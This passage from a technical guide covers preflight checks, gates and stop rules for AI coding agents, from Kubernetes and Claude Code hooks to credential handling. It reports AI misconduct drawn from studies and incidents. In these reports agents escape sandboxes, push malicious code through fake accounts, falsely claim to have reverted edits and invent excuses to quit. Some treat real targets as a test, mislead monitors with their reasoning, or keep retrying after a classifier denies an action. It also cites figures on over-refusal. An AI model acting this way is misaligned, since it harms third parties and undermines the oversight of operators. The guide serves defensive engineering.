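| Declined, in a replay of the research model's run | About 38% | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Took a severely harmful action in a simulated hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to leave its sandbox in a simulated coding task | 59% | 15% | 0% |

The newer models are clearly better overall, but Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at one decision point, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade improves an agent's judgement in every setting.

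Anthropic gives several caveats. The replays put another model's actions into the context and sampled a single turn, so they don't show what the newer models would have done from the start. In the simulated hacking exercise, an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rate of it. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. If clumsy details gave the simulation away, their conclusion was reasonable and the result is less worrying.

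Anthropic also found signs that training can help. A version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting limits scored lower for biased reasoning than the released model. The company had left some of this training out of Mythos 5, partly because it seemed to make the model lazier. It now considers that a mistake. The analysis doesn't cover Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which are now available.

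### Unclear targets

Most agents don't work in hacking exercises, where the prompt includes an instruction to attack something. Two benchmarks test agents on ordinary software work.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 families of operations tasks such as deleting an old branch or restarting a deployment. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for 2,208 prompts in all. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained development system or a shared production one. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. A program scores each run by comparing the state of the environment before and after.

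The researchers tested three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) in five combinations of model and harness. No human approved individual actions. The table covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Change in the instruction | Wrong target | Correct action and nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Target: from uniquely named to vague ("the old one") | 9.6% to 75.1% | 67.9% to 8.6% |
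| Action: from fully stated to vague | 31.9% to 50.4% | 50.9% to 29.4% |
| Possible damage: from contained to shared | 37.3% to 37.6% | 42.4% to 43.0% |

Agents mostly guessed when the target was unclear, and they acted almost as often when the instruction placed the work on a shared production system (64.0% of runs) as on a contained one (65.5%). An operator therefore can't count on agents like these to be more careful in production without a separate control. Ji and colleagues note that possible damage was the weaker manipulation because they varied it over only two levels, compared with four for the target.

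A preflight check should resolve the target before the agent sees the task. If the harness has confirmed the UID of `checkout` and gives the agent the exact name, namespace and cluster, the agent has less to guess. This solves only part of the problem, since agents with a uniquely named target still acted on a wrong one in 9.6% of the runs where they acted. Some also did more than the task required, particularly when it involved shared controls such as traffic routing and capacity.

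The harness also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness, but in only 10.5% in the open-source OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference.

### Warnings in the workspace

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model can notice what nobody listed. The benchmark has 716 tasks in isolated software projects. In 241 of them, the request is reasonable, but something in the project, such as a README file, a code comment or a configuration value, shows that carrying it out would be unsafe. For example, a database reset may be routine in development but disastrous in production. No instruction mentions the danger, so the model has to find it.

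Across 13 models, 82.5% of runs on these tasks included a harmful violation, not counting runs where the model failed to do the task or refused it needlessly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 63.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 66.5%. The other eleven, open models from families including DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, ranged from 78.3% to 91.9%. The overall rate was lower, at 70.1%, on the tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the project.

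Hu and colleagues reran 100 tasks sampled from the whole benchmark in three different harnesses. The warning tasks remained the hardest in each, with average rates between 79% and 84%, so the result doesn't depend on one harness. Real cloud permissions or company policies might have stopped some of the harmful actions, but the projects ran in containers without them.

A model may still be useful as a second check. In SABER, Opus 4.6 avoided harm in about 37% of the counted runs on warning tasks, and a program with a fixed list of values might have caught none of those dangers. SABER also shows that a warning in a README is poor protection by itself. If the platform team knows that a database must not be reset, that fact belongs in the approved-context record and the database's permissions.

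Both benchmarks tested models that have since been surpassed, and neither covers Claude Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. The Anthropic results give some reason to expect newer models to do better, but Hu and colleagues found that a newer model could also be more harmful. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed at fewer tasks than DeepSeek-V3 but had a higher rate of harmful violations (79.6% against 72.4%), perhaps because it more often got far enough to do damage.

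### When a model's probing looks like an escape

One way to use a model's judgement is to let the agent investigate its own environment, but a careful investigation can look like an attack. An agent that tries unlisted addresses, queries the cloud metadata service and searches for credentials is doing much of what an agent trying to escape would do.

Anthropic now runs a live classifier on its internal evaluations of pre-release models. It detects attempts by a model to aggressively probe its environment or escape from it, as well as unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic has deployed a similar classifier in higher-risk training environments. The company later reported that these blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

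Suppose an agent in such an environment sends a request to an outside server to check that the network is closed. If the request fails, the classifier may ignore it or count it as probing. If the request succeeds, the classifier should end the task, which is the right outcome. But the alert may describe an escape attempt when the real fault is a missing firewall rule, and the team could investigate the wrong problem.

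The harness should send the probes itself, from its own process, before the model receives the task, so that a monitoring classifier can recognise them by their source. Once the model starts, it has no reason to probe the network, so an alert about probing is stronger evidence of an escape attempt. Telling the classifier to ignore anything the agent calls a preflight check would be risky, because an agent could give that label to an actual escape attempt.

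Open-ended probing by a model is still appropriate in some cases. The supervised escape test that Anthropic asks of outside evaluators relies on it. But an agent that decides to test its boundaries halfway through an ordinary job has neither authorisation nor supervision.

### Models that suspect a test

Models are also increasingly likely to act on a suspicion that their situation is a test, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. More generally, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation.)

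cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure of this suspicion from Anthropic's own audits, which counts only cases where internal signs of it connect to a concrete choice. That happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. It could make a model more careful, because it expects someone to be watching, or more reckless, because it expects no real consequences.

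The reckless version is the dangerous one for a preflight check, because a model that suspects a test can dismiss real evidence as part of the test. Mythos 5 did this when security companies' scanners installed its package and it mistook them for scripted parts of one. Anthropic suggests that training may be the cause. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

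UK AISI found similar reasoning in a separate incident during its own testing. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

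XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models' better results come from improved training or from awareness of being tested. If awareness explains much of the improvement, these models may behave less well in real work than their scores suggest.

In its published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic advises the model to behave "as if the consequences may be real". That is good advice for an agent, but an operator can't verify that a particular model will follow it. The decision to start should not depend on whether the model thinks it is in a test. A comparison of two cluster UIDs gives the same result either way.

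### Letting the model only add reasons to stop

The two approaches can work together if fixed code first decides on every fact in the approved-context record. A model may then object to starting, but it can't approve a start that the code has refused.

1. The harness runs the probes and compares the results with the record. A mismatch or an unknown result stops the run, and no model takes part in that decision.
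2. If every field matches, the harness gives the record and the raw probe outputs to a fresh model instance that has not seen the agent's conversation.
3. This reviewer either reports no objection or describes a specific problem and cites the output that shows it.
4. A person examines any objection. If it is sound, the team corrects the environment and adds the fact to the record, so that code checks it next time.

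| Code | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All required fields match | No objection | The agent starts |
| All required fields match | Objection | The start waits for a person |
| Mismatch | Any opinion | The agent does not start |
| Unknown result | Any opinion | The agent does not start until a repeated probe gives a match |

In the shop's case, code would stop the agent in the runtime that points to production, even if the reviewer accepted the note about a rebuilt cluster. The reviewer might catch the label on `checkout` about live traffic. If it did, the team could add a rule that the deployment must not have that label.

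When a probe's result is unknown, the reviewer can suggest a cause, such as a wrong proxy setting that made the probe time out. The harness can correct the setting and run the probe again, but the suggestion doesn't count as a match.

SABER's scoring works on the same principle. Rules check for harmful commands and changes, and a language model checks for harm that the rules can't express. A run counts as harmful if either finds a violation, so the model can't cancel a violation that the rules found.

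Letting a reviewer overrule the code can make the check worse than code alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that code catches 90 of 100 faulty environments and a reviewer notices 4 of the other 10. If the reviewer can only object, the two together catch 94. If it can also overrule the code, and wrongly does so in 20 of the 90 cases, they catch only 74.

The same restriction limits what an attacker can do with text planted in the runtime. A false assurance in a file may keep the reviewer from objecting, but it can't turn a mismatch into a match. A planted warning could cause an unnecessary stop, but that is much less harmful than an unapproved start.

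#### What to show the reviewer

The reviewer should see raw outputs, not the agent's account of them, because agents sometimes make false claims about their checks. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among issues that users had reported on GitHub. In one, a developer had told the agent not to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed that it had reverted the change and that `git diff` showed no differences. Reported issues can't show how often this happens. If the harness runs `git diff` itself, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

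Another reason to leave out the agent's reasoning is that it can mislead a monitor. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers showed it the same actions and outputs without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

In other settings, removing the reasoning can make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the model hadn't detected the harm and written about it. During a run, it may be worth using one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, with either able to stop the agent. The preflight reviewer loses nothing because there is no reasoning to read before the first action.

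#### The cost of false alarms

A reviewer that can only object will sometimes object to a sound environment. If it does so 2% of the time and a company starts 500 agents a day in sound environments, someone has to read about ten unnecessary objections daily. People who see many false alarms tend to approve environments without reading the objections, so they would miss the valid ones too.

The most cautious models may be the worst in this respect. Before building SABER, Hu and colleagues ran their 13 models on XSTest, a benchmark that measures how often models comply with safe requests. Opus 4.6 complied with 32.2% and GPT-5.4 with 53.6%. These were the two lowest rates, and the same two models did the least harm on SABER. XSTest uses written requests instead of probe results, so the rates won't carry over directly, but the tendency to be overcautious might.

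Objections are quicker to check if the reviewer must cite a specific output. A team can test the reviewer before relying on it by giving it outputs from environments known to be sound and from ones with a deliberate fault that the record doesn't cover. Neither Anthropic's experiments nor the two benchmarks tested a preflight reviewer like this, so nobody knows yet how many real faults it would find. If it finds few and raises many false alarms, the team can drop it without changing which mismatches the code stops.

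Once the agent starts, it should have the same one-way power. It may stop whenever something looks wrong, even if every check has passed, but it may not override the harness's decision to stop. Some models will stop if the harness gives them a clear way to do so, as the research model did in Anthropic's replays when it had a command for ending the task.

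## Stopping when the facts differ

The harness needs a rule for deciding from the probe results whether to start or stop, so the approved-context record can label each fact as required, forbidden or advisory. A required fact, such as the staging cluster's UID, must match the record. A forbidden fact, such as a working connection to the production cluster, must be absent. The harness logs an advisory fact, such as the free disk space, but doesn't use it in the decision.

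```
decide(record, results):
    if the record is missing, expired or unapproved:  STOP
    for each forbidden fact:
        if a probe found it:          STOP, alert the owner at once
        if the result is unknown:     STOP, repair the probe
    for each required fact:
        if it differs:                STOP, correct environment or approval
        if the result is unknown:     STOP, repair the probe
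    for each advisory fact:
        if it differs or is unknown:  write it to the log
    START
```

The harness reaches `START` only if nothing above it has stopped the run. The program that calls `decide` should treat any other outcome, including a crash or an empty reply, as `STOP`.

Excess permissions are harder to label, because no record can list everything an agent should be unable to do. The harness should stop if an unlisted permission would let the agent change anything outside its approved targets, read secrets or edit the record. An unlisted permission to read harmless information, such as the names of other deployments, can be labelled advisory. A team that introduces this check may find that most of its agents have too much access, and stopping them all at once could be impractical. The approver can then add an exception for a particular permission, with an expiry date, to give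 someone time to remove the permission.

### Why an unknown result should stop the run

A wrong start usually costs far more than an unnecessary stop. When a probe returns an unknown result, stopping is cheaper on average if the probability that the environment is wrong, multiplied by the cost of starting the agent there, exceeds the cost of stopping. If a stop costs $50 in delay and restarting the wrong cluster costs $100,000, the harness should stop whenever that probability is above 1 in 2,000.

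The chance is often higher than that because the fault itself can cause the unknown result. For example, a runtime on the wrong network can't reach the staging cluster, so the query for the cluster's UID times out. A harness that ignored timeouts would start the agent on the wrong network.

The main objection is that unreliable probes will halt useful work. Suppose a check has 20 required probes, and brief network problems make each one inconclusive 1% of the time. At least one probe will then be inconclusive in about 18% of runs (1 − 0.99^20). A team that loses that many runs will probably turn the check off.

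Retries solve most of this problem. If the harness tries each probe up to three times and the failures are independent, only about one run in 50,000 will still have an unknown result. But failures tend to cluster, because an overloaded server may stay overloaded for a minute. The harness should therefore wait longer before each new attempt.

The harness should retry a check when the result is unknown, but never when it is a mismatch. If a misconfigured gateway sends half of all requests to staging and half to production, a single query has a 50% chance of exposing the fault. A harness that accepts any match in three attempts will miss the fault 87.5% of the time.

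Each probe needs a time limit, and so does the whole check. If the harness hasn't established a required fact when time runs out, it treats that fact as unknown and doesn't start the agent.

Making some facts advisory also reduces unnecessary stops. A fact should be required if getting it wrong could let the agent do something unapproved. Baeldung's check stops the run if the build tool is missing. This saves time but doesn't prevent any unapproved access, so another team could reasonably make that fact advisory. Song makes a similar distinction when grading agents. If a grader can't reach a verdict, Song counts the result as a failure under a safety rule, but leaves it out of the score and reports it separately under a quality rule.

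The approver should label each fact as advisory or not when writing the record, because someone whose run has just stopped has an obvious reason to call the fact that stopped it advisory.

### Where to put the gate

The gate is where a failed check stops the agent from acting. Common places for it are a container that runs before the agent's container, a step in the harness at the start of the session, a hook before each tool call, and the system that issues credentials.

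#### A container that finishes first

In Kubernetes, containers that run together form a pod. A pod can include init containers, which must finish successfully before the main containers start. If the check runs in an init container and fails, the agent's container never starts.

By default, however, Kubernetes reruns a failed init container until it succeeds, so it would repeat the check after a mismatch. Setting the pod's restart policy to `Never` makes the whole pod fail instead. If a Kubernetes Job created the pod, the Job may still start a replacement unless its `backoffLimit` is zero.

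An init container shares the agent's network, so it is a good place for network probes. But its image, environment variables and mounted files can all differ from those in the agent's container, so a search for leftover credentials there could miss one that the agent will have.

#### A step at the start of the session

A team that writes its own harness can run the check before sending the model anything. With an existing tool such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a short shell command can do the same:

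```
/opt/preflight/check && claude -p "$TASK"
```

The shell starts Claude Code only if the check exits with status 0. If the check crashes or its file is missing, the agent doesn't start.

Claude Code also has hooks, which are programs or requests that it runs automatically at fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a session-start hook can't block the session. If it exits with status 2, which can block an action in other types of hooks, Claude Code displays the error and continues. Hooks can also return a `continue: false` field that stops Claude, but because the reference says session-start hooks can't block, a team should test whether the field works at session start before relying on it.

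A hook that runs when someone submits a prompt can block the prompt before it reaches Claude. Its default time limit is 30 seconds, and the shop's network controls take a full minute. With the default settings, Claude Code would cancel the shop's check halfway through and send the prompt anyway. The team can avoid this by setting a longer limit and telling Claude Code to block the prompt if the hook fails:

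```
"UserPromptSubmit": [{
  "hooks": [{
    "type": "command",
    "command": "/opt/preflight/check",
    "args": [],
    "timeout": 300,
    "onFailure": "block"
  }]
}]
```

The `onFailure` setting requires Claude Code 2.1.295 or later. It works for hooks that run a command or send an HTTP request, but Anthropic doesn't list it for hooks that call an MCP tool.

Other session-start hooks can set environment variables for the agent's later shell commands, including the cloud profile. A check that runs without those variables could confirm one account while the agent's commands use another. Setting them before both the check and Claude Code start is safer.

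#### A hook before each tool call

A hook that runs before each tool call can check the command the agent is about to run, so it could have compared the two database addresses in the Prisma incident.

These hooks also let the action go ahead by default if they crash, time out or can't start. Exit codes often cause mistakes too, because status 1, the usual Unix code for failure, doesn't normally block anything. Baeldung's check exits with 1 for a broken rule and 2 for a usage error. If someone attached it to Claude Code unchanged, it would block the agent over a missing argument but let it continue on the wrong branch.

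A hook that runs before tool calls doesn't cover files that a user adds to the prompt with `@`, because Claude Code reads those without a tool call. An agent that can edit the project's settings file could also remove the hook, because Claude Code normally applies edits to hook settings during a session. If administrators put the hook in managed settings instead, project and user settings can't disable it.

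#### Withholding credentials

The harness can start the runtime without the agent's credentials and issue them only after the check passes. Some probes need those credentials, so the harness can give them a short-lived copy and revoke it if any probe finds a mismatch.

This protects the approved systems even if someone starts the agent in a way that skips the check, because those systems will reject its requests. It doesn't protect anything the agent can reach without the withheld credentials. For example, it would not have closed the direct internet connection in the Claude Opus 4.7 runs.

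| Gate | What it can stop | If the check crashes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init container | The agent's container | The agent doesn't start, but Kubernetes may retry | Different files and variables |
| Wrapper command or own harness | The whole session | The agent doesn't start | Someone can start the agent without it |
| Claude Code session-start hook | Nothing, by exit code | The session continues | Can't serve as a gate by itself |
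| Claude Code prompt hook | The prompt | The prompt goes through, unless `onFailure` is `block` | Short default time limit |
| Claude Code tool-call hook | One tool call | The call can go ahead, unless `onFailure` is `block` | The agent keeps running |
| Withheld credentials | Requests that need them | The harness issues nothing | Open networks and leftover credentials |

The best combination for the shop is a check in the harness and credentials that depend on the check's result. A tool-call hook is worth adding for commands that specify their own target, and it can repeat some checks later in the run.

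### Who may correct a mismatch

The agent should not repair the mismatch itself. If the shop's agent switched kubeconfig contexts until the UID matched, each attempt would send a credential to a cluster that nobody had confirmed. Even if it eventually found the staging cluster, the leftover production credential would still be in the runtime for another tool to use. If the check compared only context names, the agent could pass it by renaming the production context.

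An agent can't tell from a mismatch, such as a new cluster UID, whether the environment or the record is wrong. The PocketOS agent deleted production data while trying to fix a mismatch on its own.

After a preflight mismatch, ending the run is safer than refusing a single command, because the agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another command. Anthropic tested how Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier can deny actions before they run, would have handled the company's incidents. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar, which the classifier also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a denial but continued its reconnaissance.

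The only automatic repair the harness can make is to discard the runtime, build a new one from the approved image and repeat every check, rather than changing settings until the checks pass. It should rebuild only once and keep the report of the original failure, because a fault that disappears after a rebuild may return.

If the environment is still wrong, the platform team corrects it. The people who maintain the harness repair faulty probes. Only the approver may change the record, after the affected system's owner has confirmed the new value. The person whose run stopped can propose a change but should not approve it. Song splits responsibility for a behaviour contract in a similar way. A business owner approves what the agent should do, and an engineering lead helps write the evidence requirements and maintains the tests.

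### What the stop report contains

Whoever has to fix the problem needs the expected value, the observed value, the probe that produced it and the time. For the shop's misleading `staging` context, the report could look like this:

```
Agent:     restart-agent, run 2214
Time:      2026-12-04 09:15:22 UTC
Record:    version 5
Check:     cluster server address (required)
Result:    MISMATCH, production address
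Expected:  https://k8s-staging.example.net
Observed:  https://k8s-prod.example.net
Probe:     kubectl config view --minify
Attempts:  1
Not run:   cluster identity, cluster permissions
Owner:     platform team
```

The "Not run" line appears because the harness stopped before sending a credential to the wrong server. The harness should still finish any remaining probes that are safe and report every problem together. Baeldung's check stops at the first failure, so finding two problems in a working copy takes two attempts.

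The report of an unknown result needs to include the error message and the number of attempts, and to leave the observed value blank. Baeldung's program combines a command's errors with its normal output, so outside a Git repository it reports Git's error message as the name of the current branch. The program correctly stops the run, but it reports a wrong branch when the real problem is a missing repository.

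The report must not contain secrets. A Git address can include a token before the host name, and a proxy address can include a password, so the harness has to remove them before recording the address. `kubectl config view` hides credentials unless it is run with `--raw`. For a leftover credential, the report should give the file path, the credential's type and any identifier its issuer uses for it, so the owner can revoke it without seeing the value.

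The harness should send the report to people and store it where the agent can't edit it. In Claude Code, the error message from a blocked tool call goes to Claude, so any secret in it would enter the model's context. The message for a blocked prompt goes only to the user, but it includes the original prompt by default, and Claude Code saves the message in the session's transcript.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

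An agent needs a working way to end the task if it discovers a problem that the preflight check missed. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 didn't have one. According to Anthropic, the model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because Anthropic's evaluation harness was misconfigured.

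The model tried to give up seven more times, and the session ended only when its token budget ran out. Its first attempt to stop came before it began exploring, so a working abort command would probably have prevented its break-in at a third party.

Anthropic also replayed the internal research model's incident with a working exit. The researchers added an instruction that the model could end the task with a particular command if an environment failure made the task impossible. They required a valid reason and promised no penalty. The model quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay started from the later point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

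This is good evidence that an exit can help, though it comes from one model in one incident. The instruction also combined a command with a promise of no penalty, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The difference between 100% and 40% suggests offering the exit as early as possible, before the agent has found another explanation for what it sees.

Without the exit, the same model stopped much less reliably. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company and withdrawn. The model withdrew again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. These replays started from a different point, so the comparison isn't direct, but they are a reason not to rely on the model to stop when it has no clear way to do so. The harness also affects other cautious behaviour, such as how often agents ask for clarification.

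The exit command needs testing like any other part of the harness. A team can start an agent in a spare runtime, have it use the command and confirm that the session ends. If the command fails during a real run, the harness should still stop the run because the agent tried to exit.

Some hooks can accidentally keep an agent running. In Claude Code, a hook that runs when Claude finishes can send it back to work by exiting with status 2. Anthropic disables `onFailure: "block"` for these hooks because a broken hook could otherwise keep Claude working on a problem that Claude can't fix. Claude Code also doesn't run tool-call hooks for its `EndConversation` tool, so a hook that blocks every other tool call can't block `EndConversation`.

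An easy exit may lead some agents to abandon tasks they could have finished. In its analysis of Mythos 5's training, Anthropic found that 18.6% of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning involved a manufactured excuse to give up. The harness can limit this by ending the run immediately, then checking the agent's stated reason with code. For example, if the agent reported that the cluster was unreachable, the harness can repeat the connection probe. An unnecessary exit wastes some work, but refusing a justified one can lead to damage like that in the Opus 4.6 case.

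### False alarms and overrides

Even an accurate check can produce more false alarms than justified stops, because most environments are sound. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 runs have misconfigured environments. The check detects 95% of those and wrongly stops 2% of the other runs.

- It stops 9.5 of the 10 misconfigured runs on average (10 × 0.95).
- It also stops 19.8 of the 990 sound runs (990 × 0.02).
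- That makes about 29 stops, of which 32% are justified.

The table shows how this share changes when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Justified stops | False alarms | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 10 | 19.8 | 34% |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 83% |
| Only 1 run in 1,000 is misconfigured | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |

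Once the probes catch most faults, reducing false alarms does much more to make a stop believable than improving detection further. Each required probe adds to the risk of a false alarm. If 20 independent probes each give a false alarm in 0.1% of sound runs, they stop about 2% of those runs, and 40 stop about 3.9%. A new required probe should therefore cover a fault that could cause real damage and that the existing probes would miss.

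Exact comparisons reduce false alarms, because a slow network doesn't affect whether two UIDs match. Many of the remaining false alarms will come from outdated records, such as the old UID of a deployment that a release tool has recreated. The process that makes an approved change should also submit the new value to the approver, so the record is up to date before the next run.

In this example, if frequent false alarms lead staff to override 80% of stops without reading them, 7.6 of the 9.5 justified stops have no effect. The check then prevents only 1.9 of the 10 bad starts, even though it detects 95% of them.

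Anthropic describes a related problem with its training environments. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and some faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. It doesn't report how many flags were false, so it's unclear whether earlier false alarms had made the reviewers less careful.

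A preflight check should not have a general "start anyway" button. A stopped run can continue after someone corrects the environment, repairs the probe or gets a new version of the record approved, and each of these leaves a trace. In an emergency, the team can allow an exception for a single run, with a stated reason and a second person's approval. Exceptions should not be available for forbidden facts, such as a connection to production.

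The team should count stops caused by mismatches separately from those caused by unknown results. If nearly all the unknown results turn out harmless, people may start to dismiss mismatches too. The team can also occasionally start a deliberately misconfigured spare runtime, without warning the people who handle stops, to see whether they read the report or just approve an exception.

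## Keeping a passed check true during the run

A preflight check describes the environment only at the moment it runs. If the shop's check passes at 09:14 and another program points the runtime at a different cluster at 13:20, the result becomes a stale check, and the agent is relying on something that is no longer true. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. In the classic case, a program confirms that a file is safe, and someone swaps the file before the program opens it.

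### What can change after the start

Several kinds of change can make a passed check stale:

- Temporary credentials expire, often within an hour, and tools fetch new ones. Each new AWS command also repeats the search for credentials, so a file that appears mid-run can change the agent's principal.
- Another process that shares the kubeconfig file can switch its current context.
- A host name can start to resolve to a different server, for example after a failover.
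- Someone can tear down the target, and the cloud provider can give its address to another customer.
- An engineer can widen the agent's permissions, or the approver can withdraw the approval.
- An MCP server can add tools during a session or change what an existing tool does.
- When a conversation grows too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary that leaves out the approved limits.

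These changes are more likely during longer runs. Anthropic reports that the runs in its four incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. At an invented rate of a 1% chance of a relevant change per hour, the chance of at least one in 34 hours would be 1 − 0.99^34, or about 29%.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests how much losing a stated limit could matter. Researchers gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often they did things nobody had asked for. Claude Code's rate was 0.0% when the prompt explicitly stated the authorised scope and 17.1% when it didn't. The researchers removed the statement deliberately, but a summary that drops it would leave the model in a similar position. The harness should therefore restore the approved limits after every summary. It still has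 to enforce them, because reminders about scope become less effective as a run goes on.

### How agents handle changes between steps

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first dedicated study of stale checks in AI agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early step reads something, such as a calendar, and a later step assumes it hasn't changed. Lilienthal and Hong then tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o.

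| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Tasks with a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor halts a run that is about to complete such a pair | Found 25% of vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
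| Tool fusing | Two risky calls become a single tool, so the model doesn't have to think between them | The average gap in the messaging tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That is a difference of about three runs across 66 tasks, which could easily be chance. The paper also doesn't explain why the starting figure was only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The shorter gap is the most convincing result. The monitor did badly because it judged tools by their descriptions alone, without the user's request or the agent's plan.

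Rashidi's survey, published in July 2026, covers 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments. It groups stale checks with permissions that last longer than they are needed and tools that a client vets only when it first connects. In all three cases, the system treats an authorisation as "checked once and trusted forever".

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of identifier matters. The study tested ten open-source browser agents on web pages that changed between the agent's look at the page and its click. All ten failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved there, such as an advertisement. Agents that referred to a page element by its identifier often avoided this mistake. But no design prevented errors when the element stayed in place and its content changed, as when a ticket's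 price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent pressed "buy". Similarly, a Kubernetes UID identifies the right deployment but doesn't show whether someone has changed it.

Jiang and colleagues checked for changes to the page just before each action, which cut the gap between check and action from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

Repeating a check protects well against accidental changes, but someone who can choose the moment of a change can still defeat it, because a gap remains between the check and the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database. One method checked the target and then wrote to it in a separate step. When the researchers forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of results were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of the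 method's results were unsafe, while unchecked writes reached 66% in one of the busiest settings.

### Attaching the expected identity to each action

A stronger remedy is to include the expected identity in the action itself, so that the tool or remote system refuses to act on anything else. If the remote system enforces this, it checks and acts in one step, so the target can't change in between.

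| Method | Who enforces it | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit profile, region or context | The command-line tool in the runtime | Local names that another process can redefine |
| Terraform's list of allowed accounts | Terraform's AWS plugin in the runtime | The wrong region or system in the right account, and commands outside Terraform |
| Expected owner on an S3 request | S3 | The wrong bucket in the right account, and the bucket's settings |
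| UID in a Kubernetes request | The cluster's server | A restored copy with the same UID, and changed contents |
| Version in a Kubernetes request | The cluster's server | A withdrawn approval |

The harness should fill in the expected value from the approved-context record or from its own earlier query, because a model can copy it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that allows a write only if the target's version number matches the expected one. When the model supplied the expected number, 4.9% of results were unsafe. The model had sometimes written a different number from the one it saw, and the target then changed to that number, so the guard allowed the write. No results were unsafe when the software supplied the number it had recorded. The tests used small open models, and some copied the number almost perfectly, so a stronger model may have a lower error rate.

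#### Explicit arguments

The agent that deletes expired snapshots in Ireland can name its profile and region in every command, and the shop's agent can name its configuration file and context:

```
aws --profile snapshot-agent --region eu-west-1 ...
kubectl --kubeconfig /run/agent/staging.yaml --context staging -n shop ...
```

The `--region` option overrides an inherited region variable. With `--kubeconfig`, `kubectl` reads only the specified file and ignores the `KUBECONFIG` variable, so it can't merge in configuration from a leftover value. But `staging` is still only a name defined in a file, so the protection depends on keeping that file where neither the agent nor any other job can write to it.

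The harness can add these options through a small wrapper around each tool, but the wrapper doesn't cover a Python program that the agent writes to call the same service directly.

#### Terraform's allowed accounts

Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files. Its AWS plugin accepts a list of permitted accounts:

```
provider "aws" {
  region              = "eu-west-1"
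  allowed_account_ids = ["111122223333"]
}
```

When the plugin starts, it looks up the account its credentials belong to and stops with an error if that account isn't on the list. It does this every time someone plans or applies a change, so the result is much more recent than a preflight check from that morning. The list doesn't help if staging and production share an account. An agent that edits the configuration files can delete the list, so the harness should confirm it is still there before each apply.

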